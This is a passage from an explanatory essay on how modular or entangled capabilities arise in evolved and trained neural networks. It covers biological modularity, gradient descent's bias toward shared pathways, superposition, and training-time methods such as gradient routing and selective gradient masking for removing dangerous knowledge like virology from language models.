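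Infinitely many such solutions exist, because any invertible A works if B is its inverse. A modular solution needs particular entries to be exactly zero, so a solution picked at random from a continuous range would have no chance of being modular. Simulations with four-by-four matrices reached nearly perfect fitness under both mutation rules, but A and B became modular only under the product rule. When the goal consisted of several blocks, A and B developed the same blocks.

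This also matters for the first view, whose single-layer model became modular because alternating goals left the identity matrix as the only solution. With a middle layer, A and B can still mix even when the outputs are completely specified. Something else, such as a connection cost, a mutation rule or a benefit from adapting quickly, has to favour the unmixed solutions.

The product rule works only if selection is loose enough for slightly worse networks to survive. Otherwise the population cannot escape mixed solutions. The models are also linear, and the largest matrices in the tests of speed were ten by ten. The sum rule works too in one case, when no weight can be negative, because unwanted effects then cannot cancel and the connections that cause them have to disappear. This condition does not hold in most biological networks, which contain both activation and inhibition, or in neural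 networks, which contain both positive and negative weights.

### Sparseness and noise as amplifiers

Both a connection cost and the product rule make networks sparse, but a sparse network need not be modular. Six nodes with two connections each can form two separate triangles or a single ring. Both have six connections, but Q is 0.5 for the triangles and only 0.17 for the best division of the ring. Similarly, in the matrix model, if a three-by-three goal has no zeros, the product rule removes 6 of the 18 weights in A and B, the most it can without making the answer wrong, and every output still depends on every input. Sparseness produces modules that match the task when the unnecessary connections are the ones between sub-problems.

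*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* separates the two effects with simulated networks of ten genes. Selection first favoured networks that settled into one pattern of active and inactive genes, then those that could settle into either of two patterns, depending on where they started. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five switched. Links between the groups tended to interfere with settling into both patterns, so the groups should become modules. The scores below measure how many standard deviations more modular a network is than rewired versions with the same number of connections, which removes the advantage that sparseness alone gives.

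Selection for the second pattern raised the average score from −0.1 to 2.6. It still raised the score, to 1.3, in networks with about 70 of their 100 possible connections, so modules do not require sparseness. Making two-pattern networks sparser partway through evolution increased their score from 2.2 to 2.9, but the same change did not have this effect when selection favoured only one pattern. Sparseness thus strengthened an existing pressure towards modules but did not create one. Tosh's simulations support this, since the networks did not become modular even when lost connections could never return.

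Sparseness alone also doesn't seem to explain the modularity of real gene networks. The sparseness study examined 12 developmental networks from plants, insects, mammals and other organisms. All 12 were more modular than the average of their rewired versions, although one was only 0.4 standard deviations above it.

Noise had a similar amplifying effect. In some simulations, each gene's starting state had a small chance of flipping before the network settled. Raising that chance from 1% to 5% partway through evolution increased the average score from 2.0 to 2.6. A harmful link between modules may do damage only when certain genes are active, and noise exposes the network to more of those combinations, so selection has more opportunities to remove the link. The number of connections stayed about the same, so noise did not work by making the networks sparser. Modules also formed without noise,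 as long as selection favoured both patterns.

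## The view that selection for adaptability produces modules

Most genes affect several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. If a mutation that sharpens a fly's eyesight also alters its wings and gut, the harm may outweigh the improvement. Under the third view, organisms have modules because lineages whose traits can change separately adapt faster and outlast the rest.

Wagner and Altenberg argue in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996) that improvements can accumulate only if a gain in one part usually leaves earlier gains elsewhere intact. They start from attempts to evolve computer programs. In 1959 Friedberg mutated programs' code and selected the results, but the mutations effectively randomized what the programs did. Koza succeeded in 1992 by recombining whole branches of programs. The difference was how the programs were represented, so mutation and selection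 are not enough by themselves.

Most side effects of a random mutation are harmful (Pavlicev and Wagner 2012). Even if each trait that a mutation disturbs had an even chance of escaping harm, a mutation that improves the eye but disturbs ten other traits would spare all ten only once in 1,024 times, compared with half the time for a mutation that disturbs only one other trait.

Wagner and Altenberg call an organism modular if each of its genes mostly affects traits that serve the same function. In their example, switching on a gene called *eyeless* in the wrong tissue makes a fly grow a complete eye, with a cornea and working light receptors, on its wing, leg or antenna. Their definition depends on the effects of a change and not on wiring, so it is close to the functional definition that matters for removing a capability.

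Some comparisons between species fit the argument. The lengths of mammals' forelimbs and hindlimbs usually vary together, but in bats, whose forelimbs became wings, the two are not significantly correlated. Parts with separate functions therefore seem to vary separately, although this does not establish that selection for adaptability caused the separation.

### An advantage that comes too late

Natural selection cannot favour a trait because it will be useful later. Two flies with identical bodies leave equally many offspring on average, even if one has modular genes and the other has tangled ones. The difference matters only when mutations arise. Kashtan and his co-workers found that mutations linking modules together often raise fitness slightly, so modularity may disappear before it can help. Wagner and Altenberg accept that modularity can evolve only through an association with something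 that selection favours directly.

A gene variant that makes useful mutations more common shares a genome with the mutations it helps to produce, so it can spread along with them, a process called hitchhiking. But sexual reproduction shuffles genomes and soon separates the variant from those mutations. Wagner and Altenberg conclude that hitchhiking works only without this shuffling.

Selection between lineages can work even in sexual species, because separate species do not mix their genes. When conditions change, species whose traits are hard to change separately may die out while modular ones survive. The weakness of this reply is that species replace one another much more slowly than individuals do, so selection within each species has many generations to erode modularity.

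Frequent environmental change shortens the wait. Suppose modularity costs a lineage 1% of its offspring in each generation, but the lineage grows by 30% relative to its rivals whenever the environment changes. After T generations and one change, its relative size is

1.3 × 0.99ᵀ

which is above 1 only if T is 26 or less. With these invented figures, modularity would spread if the environment changed every 20 generations, as the goals did in the 2005 circuit experiments, and disappear if it changed every 100. In this form, the view largely merges with the theory of modularly varying goals.

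Wagner and Altenberg also describe a more immediate benefit of weakening the genetic links between two traits when selection pushes one in a new direction and holds the other steady. In a simulation with 100 genes and a population of 200, mutations came to affect the first trait more and the second less, but this took about 4,000 generations and was much slower than the evolution of the traits themselves. They concluded that too little was known to judge how plausible such models were. Andreas Wagner (2022), a different Wagner, still called it a challenging question whether evolvability can itself be an adaptation.

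### Networks that must hold several patterns

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposed a mechanism that avoids the delay. A nerve cell and a muscle cell contain largely the same genes but use different combinations of them, so the same gene network must support several activity patterns within one lifetime. An animal whose network fails at this suffers immediately.

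Their model has the same design as the ten-gene simulations of sparseness described earlier, in which selection first rewards one pattern and later rewards two. To score a network, the simulation flips each gene in a target pattern with 15% probability and checks whether the network returns to the target.

Some genes reverse from one pattern to the other, while others stay constant. When the two kinds are linked, a reversing gene pushes a constant one towards the right state in one pattern and the wrong state in the other, so removing such links makes both patterns more stable. Modules evolved in the model even though the goals did not alternate.

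But modular networks remained a minority of the population, whereas in nature a module that evolves usually spreads to the whole species. Qin, Gedeon and McKay investigated this difference in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* (2018). They first used a common genetic algorithm that keeps the ten best networks in each generation and chooses each parent as the best of a small random group. Modularity fell after the second pattern was added. It rose when they stopped keeping the best networks and chose parents in proportion to their scores. Modules also evolved far more often when the simulation drew new random flips in each generation than when it reused the same ones.

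Qin and colleagues then deleted every link between the two groups in high-scoring non-modular networks, which frequently improved the score. Modular networks were therefore often better at the current task, yet evolution had not produced them. The researchers could not fully explain this, but one possibility is that deleting a single link lowers the score and only deleting all of them raises it.

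The reward for becoming modular was also small. The highest possible score under their formula is about 0.950. Networks that evolved without exchanging genes reached 0.948 with a modularity score (Q) of only 0.20. Allowing exchanges that kept modules intact raised Q to 0.34 but performance only to 0.949. Random variation in the test could easily hide such a small advantage. So even an immediate benefit may not produce modules if it is small or if no series of small steps leads to them.

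### Learning new skills without losing old ones

A similar conflict arises when a network learns during its lifetime. Training on a new task changes weights that an old task depends on, so the network loses the old skill. This is called catastrophic forgetting. It resembles retain cost because in both cases a change made for one purpose damages something else.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Each lifetime had four summer foods and four winter foods, with two of each chosen at random to be poisonous. A lifetime covered three summers and three winters, each lasting five days. An animal that remembered through the winter which summer foods were poisonous could eat safely as soon as summer returned. Evolution set the wiring of the animals' neural networks, including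 neurons that could turn learning up or down in particular connections.

Selection favored performance alone in some populations, and both performance and few connections in others. Selecting for fewer connections made the networks more modular and improved their performance. These networks learned the foods faster in their first year and remembered them better in later years. The advantage shrank but persisted when the seasons were two or four times as long.

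This is good evidence that modular networks forget less, but it counts against the idea that selection for adaptability is enough to produce them. Although both groups of populations benefited from remembering old skills, the group without a connection cost evolved less modular networks that performed worse. The task also made separation fairly easy, because summer and winter foods had separate inputs.

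### Pictures bred without a target

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, make the strongest recent case that the method used to find a network affects how separable its parts are. They hypothesize that conventional gradient descent towards a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as separate ways of adding up pencils and chickens, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. The ideal alternative is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent features apart.

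Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small neural network generated each image by computing every pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. They had no fixed target and could continue from images that others had published.

This process offers an answer to the problem of delayed benefits. Users are more likely to keep breeding from an image if small mutations produce interesting variations than if they turn it into a mess. Adaptability therefore benefits a lineage within a few generations, without anyone selecting for it deliberately.

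#### The same image from two different networks

Kumar's team took evolved networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and converted each into a standard layered network that performed exactly the same computation. For each image, they then trained a network of the same shape from random weights to reproduce it by gradient descent, using every pixel at each of 100,000 steps. The trained networks drew pictures nearly identical to those of the evolved networks. The evolved weights fitted the same architecture, so a well-organized solution was available to gradient descent in each case, but training found a different one.

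The researchers could display each unit's activity across all pixels as an image. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final output, and the intermediate units showed a disorderly patchwork.

The team then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, some weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole skull. The apple example is the closest parallel to removing a capability. Single weights in the evolved apple network could swing the stem around or change other features separately, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) used a weight that made the stem disappear.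 In the trained apple network, weights that changed the size of the apple also changed the stem.

Changing single weights would not reveal whether the trained networks were well organized along directions that combine many units, so Kumar and colleagues also changed weights along random directions. The evolved network's skull still varied coherently, while the trained network's still broke up. Networks trained with a more conventional type of unit were similarly disorganized.

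They attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later features built on existing symmetry. The evolutionary algorithm alone does not seem to explain the difference. When earlier researchers used the same kind of algorithm to evolve networks toward Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

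#### What better organization does for later changes

Lehman and Stanley tested whether the evolved networks also forget less. They retrained networks to change one region of an image, such as opening the skull's mouth, then trained them back to the original, and repeated this cycle 30 times. The evolved networks preserved the rest of the image better in all four main tests. When the new target was an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, every network forgot badly.

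The four successful targets came from changing single weights in the evolved networks, which gave those networks an advantage. To check this, the researchers asked an image-editing model for a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network still did better eventually, but its advantage in pixel error took 26 to 67 cycles to appear. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more, because training could build new, less orderly mechanisms from those units.

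A unified representation can also make removal harder. If one mechanism draws both sides of a face, deleting it damages both, just as zeroing the shared units in the earlier flu example also broke the vaccine knowledge. In a fractured representation, by contrast, deleting one copy of a mechanism may leave others that still support the dangerous capability. Good organization therefore makes removal easier only when the dangerous capability has parts of its own.

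#### From drawings to language models

The comparison covers three simple images, two of them strongly symmetric. People bred the evolved networks for appealing variations, and the researchers then judged the networks partly by whether their variations looked meaningful. Each trained network learned from only one image, so nothing in its data showed that a mouth can open or that a stem can move without the apple. A language model's training data includes the same concepts in many contexts. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, and that changes to the architecture or training method might help.

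Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, provide evidence for that last possibility. They trained a second network to compress the main network's internal activity, and rewarded the main network for activity that was easy to compress. With this addition, gradient descent produced a butterfly network with more regular internal patterns, so open-ended breeding is not the only way to get them. However, neither this experiment nor their tests on arithmetic involved removing a capability.

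Evidence from language models is harder to interpret because we cannot tell from their behaviour how they are organized inside. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed at the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general way of adding, or enough separate ones to cover both cases.

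## The view that gradient descent mixes capabilities together

Kumar and colleagues attributed the disorder in three small drawing networks to conventional gradient descent. The fourth view extends this claim to trained networks in general. Gradient descent adjusts any weight that helps reduce the loss, so a hidden unit already used for medicine will also be used for virology if it helps there. On this view, capabilities share units by default, and a capability that can be removed cleanly from a finished model is an exception.

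### Hidden layers that serve every task

This observation predates language models. Bullinaria (2001) wrote in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* that hidden layers are well known to become fully distributed under standard gradient descent, citing Plaut (1995). In a fully distributed layer, the units do not divide into groups that serve different tasks.

Sharing hidden units between tasks may not be the best arrangement, because a shared unit gets conflicting updates when one task's error pushes a weight up and the other's pushes it down. Bullinaria tested whether separate units would do better. Each network received one of nine shapes in one of nine positions on a small grid, and had to identify the shape ("what") and its position ("where"). An evolutionary algorithm set how many of the 18 hidden units served "what", "where" or both, and each network then learned its weights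 by gradient descent.

The result depended on the loss. With squared error, almost all the shared units disappeared. With cross-entropy, every unit ended up serving both tasks, and these networks learned better than the modular ones. Doubling the number of hidden units didn't change the cross-entropy result, but squared error then produced modules in only some runs. Language models are trained with a form of cross-entropy (the negative logarithm described earlier), so the result favours this view, although a network with 18 hidden units is weak evidence about a language model.

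Mixing also occurs when it doesn't help the network perform its tasks. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network with four inputs and four outputs, in which each output depended only on its own input. The network learned to mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later. As in the two-matrix example of Friedlander and colleagues, the mixed solutions vastly outnumber the separate ones. Separate pathways formed when the researchers added noise that grew with each unit's activity, but not when the noise was constant or absent.

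Larger networks look similar. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) searched for the best way to divide a trained image classifier's neurons into two groups. The best division they found kept about 60% of the connection strength, measured by squared weights, inside the groups, compared with 50% for a random division. They found a similar result in a small language model.

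### Why shared pathways learn faster

These results suggest that gradient descent fails to separate tasks. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives a reason why it should actively favour sharing pathways between tasks. The update to a weight is the sum of contributions from every task that uses that weight. A pathway that many tasks use therefore learns faster, and by the time it has finished, little error is left for the specialised pathways to learn from.

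A stripped-down version of their argument fits in a few lines. Take four equally common subjects, and suppose that in each one the right output simply equals the input. A two-layer linear network has a shared pathway, with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, which is active for every subject. Each subject i also has a pathway of its own, with weights cᵢ and dᵢ, which is active only for that subject. The network multiplies its input by ab plus cᵢdᵢ, which ought to equal 1, so the error is

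eᵢ = 1 − ab − cᵢdᵢ

If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is half the average squared error, gradient descent in very small steps changes the incoming weights at the rates

da/dt = b(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/4  and  dcᵢ/dt = dᵢeᵢ/4

The outgoing weights follow the same pattern. Let every weight start at 0.01. By symmetry the four errors stay equal, b stays equal to a, and each d stays equal to its c, which leaves

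da/dt = ae  and  dc/dt = ce/4

Relative to its size, the shared weight a grows four times as fast as each subject's own weight c, so when a has grown by some factor, c has grown by only the fourth root of that factor. Learning stops when a² + c² = 1. By then a has grown about a hundredfold, to just under 1, and c about 3.2-fold, to 0.032. The shared pathway supplies 99.9% of the output and each subject's own pathway 0.1%. On its own, the shared pathway would get halfway to the right answer in 4.6 time units, while the separate pathways would need 18.4.

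If the fourth subject is virology, deleting the pathway used only for virology lowers the output on that subject from 1 to 0.999. Deleting the shared pathway removes virology, but also removes nearly all of the network's knowledge of the other three subjects.

Saxe and his co-workers studied a richer network, which had to carry signals from any of several input domains to any of several output domains. They used seven of each and trained every input domain with only four of the output domains. The network also handled the routes it had not been trained on, because all the inputs passed through one shared internal representation. The same thing happened with 1,600 tasks made from small photographs and 10,000 made from handwritten digits.

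Shared pathways reliably dominated only when training covered about 40% of the routes and the weights started small. Large starting weights give the specialised pathways an early advantage. In the four-subject example, if every weight starts at 0.5 instead of 0.01, the shared pathway ends up producing 68% of the output for each subject, and the subject's own pathway produces 32%.

In these networks, the researchers chose in advance which pathways each input would activate. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2025) removed that restriction by analysing ordinary ReLU networks, whose units output zero when their total input is negative, so the inputs to the units determine which ones are active. The network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to list the object's properties, some of which applied in every context and others in only one.

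The trained network contained no units specific to one context, although an engineer might have given each context its own group. One group of units was active in all three contexts, and three others were each active in two. Each of these three groups produced some wrong outputs, which the other groups cancelled. Jarvis and colleagues showed that this arrangement learns faster than any other available to such a network. With four or five contexts, each context-dependent group was active in all but one, so sharing increased with the number of contexts. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the first became completely shared.

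The groups in these networks were regular, and the networks reused them systematically across contexts. But deleting a group could not remove only one context, because every group also served other contexts and corrected errors made elsewhere.

However, the speed argument depends on the training algorithm. Muon, a newer method that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, rescales each update so that the model learns strong and weak patterns in the data at about the same rate. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) repeated the routing task with ordinary gradient descent and a simplified form of Muon. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but gradient descent again found the common code, while simplified Muon memorised each pair of domains and failed on pairs it had not seen. Capabilities may therefore share less in models trained with Muon, but they would not necessarily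 be easier to remove, since the memorised pairs still passed through the same hidden layer.

### More features than dimensions

Sharing neurons also lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a colour or a topic, usually as a direction in the activity of its neurons. A layer with 100 neurons can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more than 100 features by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated features.

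In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

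Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so when one feature is active, each of its neighbours also appears to be active at about 31% strength. A ReLU can filter out such faint signals, but the interference gets worse when several features are active together. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, then when one is active, at least one of the other four is also active 34% of the time. If each is active 1% of the time, that falls to 4%, so rarer features can be stored together with less interference.

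Large networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy versions of much larger ones in which each feature has its own neuron, though they say it is very unclear how far their toy results generalise. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise says that gradient descent can pack in far more features than there are neurons, unless the architecture prevents it.

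This makes dangerous knowledge harder to remove, because most of it is rare in training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition. It adds that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions, but a loss that measures only prediction does not treat them differently from other features.

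The pentagon shows how removing one feature can damage others. If a developer erases all activity along one feature's direction, its two neighbours keep 90% of their strength and the other two features keep only 35%. In a large model, the damage to any one feature could be much smaller. For example, a feature whose direction is 84° from the erased one would lose about 1% of its strength. Superposition is therefore a stronger objection to deleting neurons than to erasing directions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that functions can occupy separate subspaces even when individual neurons have mixed roles.

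### Narrow skills that depend on broad ones

A dangerous skill may also be hard to isolate because the model builds it out of ordinary ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained networks on four simple skills, each the parity of a different set of four bits, and one composite skill, the parity of all 16.

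When the training data covered all five skills equally, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill within two billion examples. When the data covered only the composite skill, none of the 40 did, even though they saw five times as many examples of it. This is probably because a network first learns the four simple parities and then combines them, which is much easier than learning a 16-bit parity directly.

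If dangerous skills are built like this, removing one leaves its components in place. A network that lost only the final step would have to relearn how to combine four values instead of 16 bits, so the skill could return quickly even though it had really been removed. A model trained without the dangerous text would also have these components, which is one reason to compare relearning speeds with a filtered model instead of an untrained one. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and note that many narrow systems learn well from narrow data, such as self-driving cars, which don't need training on internet text.

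They then trained networks on two composite skills that used entirely different bits, and tried to remove one skill while keeping the other. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep, then did some retraining. Often they could still recover part of the unwanted skill after deleting as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted one. How entangled the skills were varied a lot with the random starting weights, and in some networks the unwanted skill disappeared permanently. It also disappeared when they first trained on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero.

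Researchers tried to keep the ability to predict Python code in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. After moderate retraining, deleting the neurons that seemed least important to Python worked no better than deleting neurons at random. Apparently the model had no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their method could find. The method was simple, and they did not measure the effect on the model's other skills, so the experiment is better evidence about where the skill is stored than about whether anyone could remove it.

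### What the view predicts for unlearning

Suppose a developer tries to remove virology from the trained four-subject network by training it to output 0 on virology and keep the correct output on the other three subjects. The shared pathway changes first, because its weights are large and each weight's update is proportional to its partner weight. The pathway's output falls from about 1 towards 0.75, the average of the four new targets. When it reaches 0.75, the three subjects the developer wanted to keep have each lost a quarter of their output, and virology still has three-quarters of its own.

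Further training can fix this in two ways. The three retained subjects could move into their own pathways while the shared one shrinks to zero, which would remove virology from the network. Or virology's own pathway could grow to −1 and cancel the shared pathway, which would return to 1. Cancelling requires only one separate pathway to grow instead of three, and the error driving that growth is three times as large (0.75 against 0.25). Both favor cancelling, but the outcome also depends on the small weights from which the separate pathways start. If virology is cancelled, the network outputs nothing on it, but the shared pathway still holds the capability, and a little retraining to weaken the cancelling pathway would bring it back.

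This view predicts that attempts to remove a capability will damage neighbouring knowledge and will only suppress the capability itself. The second prediction fits the result of Shilov and colleagues, whose unlearned model quickly regained its biology knowledge. The first implies that these attempts should damage knowledge of adjacent subjects more than distant ones, and that the damage should increase with entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues tested the effect of entanglement by varying it directly.

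### When tasks have little in common

The speed advantage exists only when tasks need some of the same computation. If two of the four subjects needed an output of 1 and the other two an output of −1, their updates to the shared pathway would cancel, and each subject would have to rely on its own pathway. Saxe and colleagues therefore limit their claim of a bias towards shared representations to cases where sharing is possible.

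Some networks do form separate parts for different tasks during training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites image networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects and developed a separate part for each. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the same work and a similar finding in recurrent networks, and suggests that training on many tasks may promote modules for the reason Kashtan and Alon gave. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when neurons should specialise in single variables and when they should mix them, though only for networks whose activity can't be negative and is penalised for the energy it uses.

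Unrelated capabilities don't always separate, though. The four functions that Qian and colleagues used were unrelated, as were the two composite parities, but the networks often mixed them anyway. Superposition works in the opposite direction from the speed argument, because features that seldom occur together interfere least when they share neurons. A model might process virology through the same pathways as medicine because both use the same biology, and store parts of it in the same neurons as medieval poetry because the two almost never appear in the same text. The overlap with medicine is the harder problem for a developer, because erasing a direction could leave the poetry intact but not medical knowledge that relies on the same computation. How cleanly the dangerous part of virology can be removed therefore depends largely on how far it overlaps with the useful part.

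## The view that separation must be imposed during training

Under the fifth view, developers should decide before training which part of the network will learn from dangerous text, and delete that part afterwards, rather than wait for capabilities to separate by themselves. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general method for doing this.

Imposing separation during training reduces the need to search for a capability inside a finished model, because the developer has already chosen where to put it. Cloud's team points to earlier work in which researchers deleted the parts of a network that seemed to hold a concept, and the network relearned it very quickly. It may have done so because the researchers had missed some of the relevant parts.

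### Choosing which weights learn

Training works backwards from the loss to calculate how each weight should change. The effect of a unit's output v on the loss L is the sum of its effects through every unit u that it feeds:

∂L/∂v = sum over u of (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v)

Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α, which the developer can set differently for each piece of text. Ordinary training has α = 1 everywhere. Setting α to 0 on a connection stops the weights behind it from learning from that text through that connection. The forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, stays the same. The whole network therefore helps to predict a virology paper, but only the part the developer chose learns from it.

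Cloud's group first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty on the size of the numbers in the code. To check the result, they trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, the two groups share a lot, since a network trained on only one group learns a code that also works well for the other.

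The three-step procedure Expand, Route, Ablate was tested on a language model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The forget data were the 20% of stories that contained words such as "forest" or "tree".

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons, with random weights, to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On selected words in the forest stories, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, possibly to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
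3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

Routed models did worse on the retain stories, and their performance fell further as the researchers routed more text. When they had labelled every forest story, a filtered model also withstood retraining better than a routed one.

A test on a larger model, with 700 million weights, had the same problem. For 20 words and fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", the researchers routed learning to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by about 1.7 on hazardous biology texts and about 1.9 on ordinary web text. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, and retrained it on two of the hazardous texts. The loss ended up 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on hazardous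 biology. Most of the initial rise was therefore general damage, but some was specific to biology. The rise on hazardous biology was still 0.17 when the researchers left the routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words.

### Why incomplete labels can be enough

The case for routing rests mainly on what happens when the labels are incomplete. If a developer can label dangerous text, leaving it out of training seems simpler, but a filtered model still learns from any dangerous text that the filter misses. When Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories and treated the rest as retain data, routing removed more of the targeted capability than filtering did, and the advantage remained after retraining on 64 forest stories.

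They attribute this to absorption, the tendency of unlabelled text on a topic to be learned mostly by the parameters already assigned to that topic. Training on labelled text first builds useful features in the reserved part of the network. Those features also respond to similar unlabelled text and reduce the error on it. With little error left, training does little to build the same features in the rest of the network. This resembles the race between pathways in the four-subject network, except that the developer gives the reserved part a head start.

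In another experiment, Cloud's team routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of a language model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed.

A comparison with an older design supports the explanation. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gave a language model a separate group of units, called an expert, for each of eight kinds of text, such as court opinions and medical papers. Removing an expert partly removes its subject. But only one expert runs at a time, so an expert for forest stories never helps predict an unlabelled forest story and cannot absorb it. When Cloud and colleagues tested this design, it removed forest stories successfully only when every one of them had a label.

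### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version of the method. A language model's layers contain attention heads, which move information between words, and feed-forward units, which process each word separately. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Training then proceeds differently depending on how the data is labeled.

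| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | The whole network runs | Gradients of the general weights become zero | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled safe | Reserved weights become zero | Ordinary | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | The whole network runs | Ordinary | All weights |

The rule for safe text trains the general weights to work without the reserved ones, which reduces the damage when the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. For dangerous text, Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally and then discard those of the general weights. Cloud's team instead used masks that blocked the learning signal as it passed through the network, which changed what other weights learned and still let some dangerous text update the general weights.

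#### Measuring what leaks

They first tested how much of a capability leaks into the general weights. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove, and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. They measured the leak by how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to reach the same loss on Spanish. In one run, the general weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000. That is a leak of about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for data filtering.

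Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. These are very small models, and two languages share less vocabulary than virology and medicine do.

The researchers also looked for absorption directly by measuring how large a trained model's updates would be without masks. Spanish text produced much larger updates in the reserved weights than English text did, as the theory predicts. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages. The size of an update does not show what the model learns from it, so the measurement supports absorption but does not fully explain why so little leaked.

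#### Biology in Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment had no artificial label errors, but its labels were still imperfect because articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology. Shilov's team labelled the biology articles as dangerous and 10% of the others as safe, and left the rest unlabelled. They compared the result with the two filters described earlier, the one that dropped only biology and the strict one that also dropped adjacent subjects.

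At any given loss on general knowledge, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. Its final loss on adjacent subjects fell between theirs. It had apparently learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter discarded, but less biology from those articles than the model with the weaker filter did. However, the masked model needed about 5% more computation to match an unfiltered model on general knowledge.

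Removal also held up under retraining. The masked model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered model and seven times as many as the RMU model. The masked model was slightly worse in general, which could slow relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that they had stopped early, at the same loss on general knowledge, its recovery eventually matched that of the model with the weaker filter. The method thus seems about as durable as filtering. Wybitul and colleagues later used the method to vary how entangled a subject was with the rest of a model.

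### Auxiliary modules for several subjects

A single reserved part lets a developer offer a model with or without biology. A developer restricting several dangerous subjects for different kinds of customers would need more combinations. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), published in July 2026, to provide them. For each dangerous subject, GRAM adds a small group of feed-forward neurons to every layer of the model. The layer's output is the output of its general neurons plus that of any module that is switched on.

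When the model trains on virology text, the general neurons and the virology module both help predict the text. The virology module learns from every batch, but the general weights stayed frozen for 70% of these batches in the smallest model and 50% in a larger one. On general text, the general weights always learn, and the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

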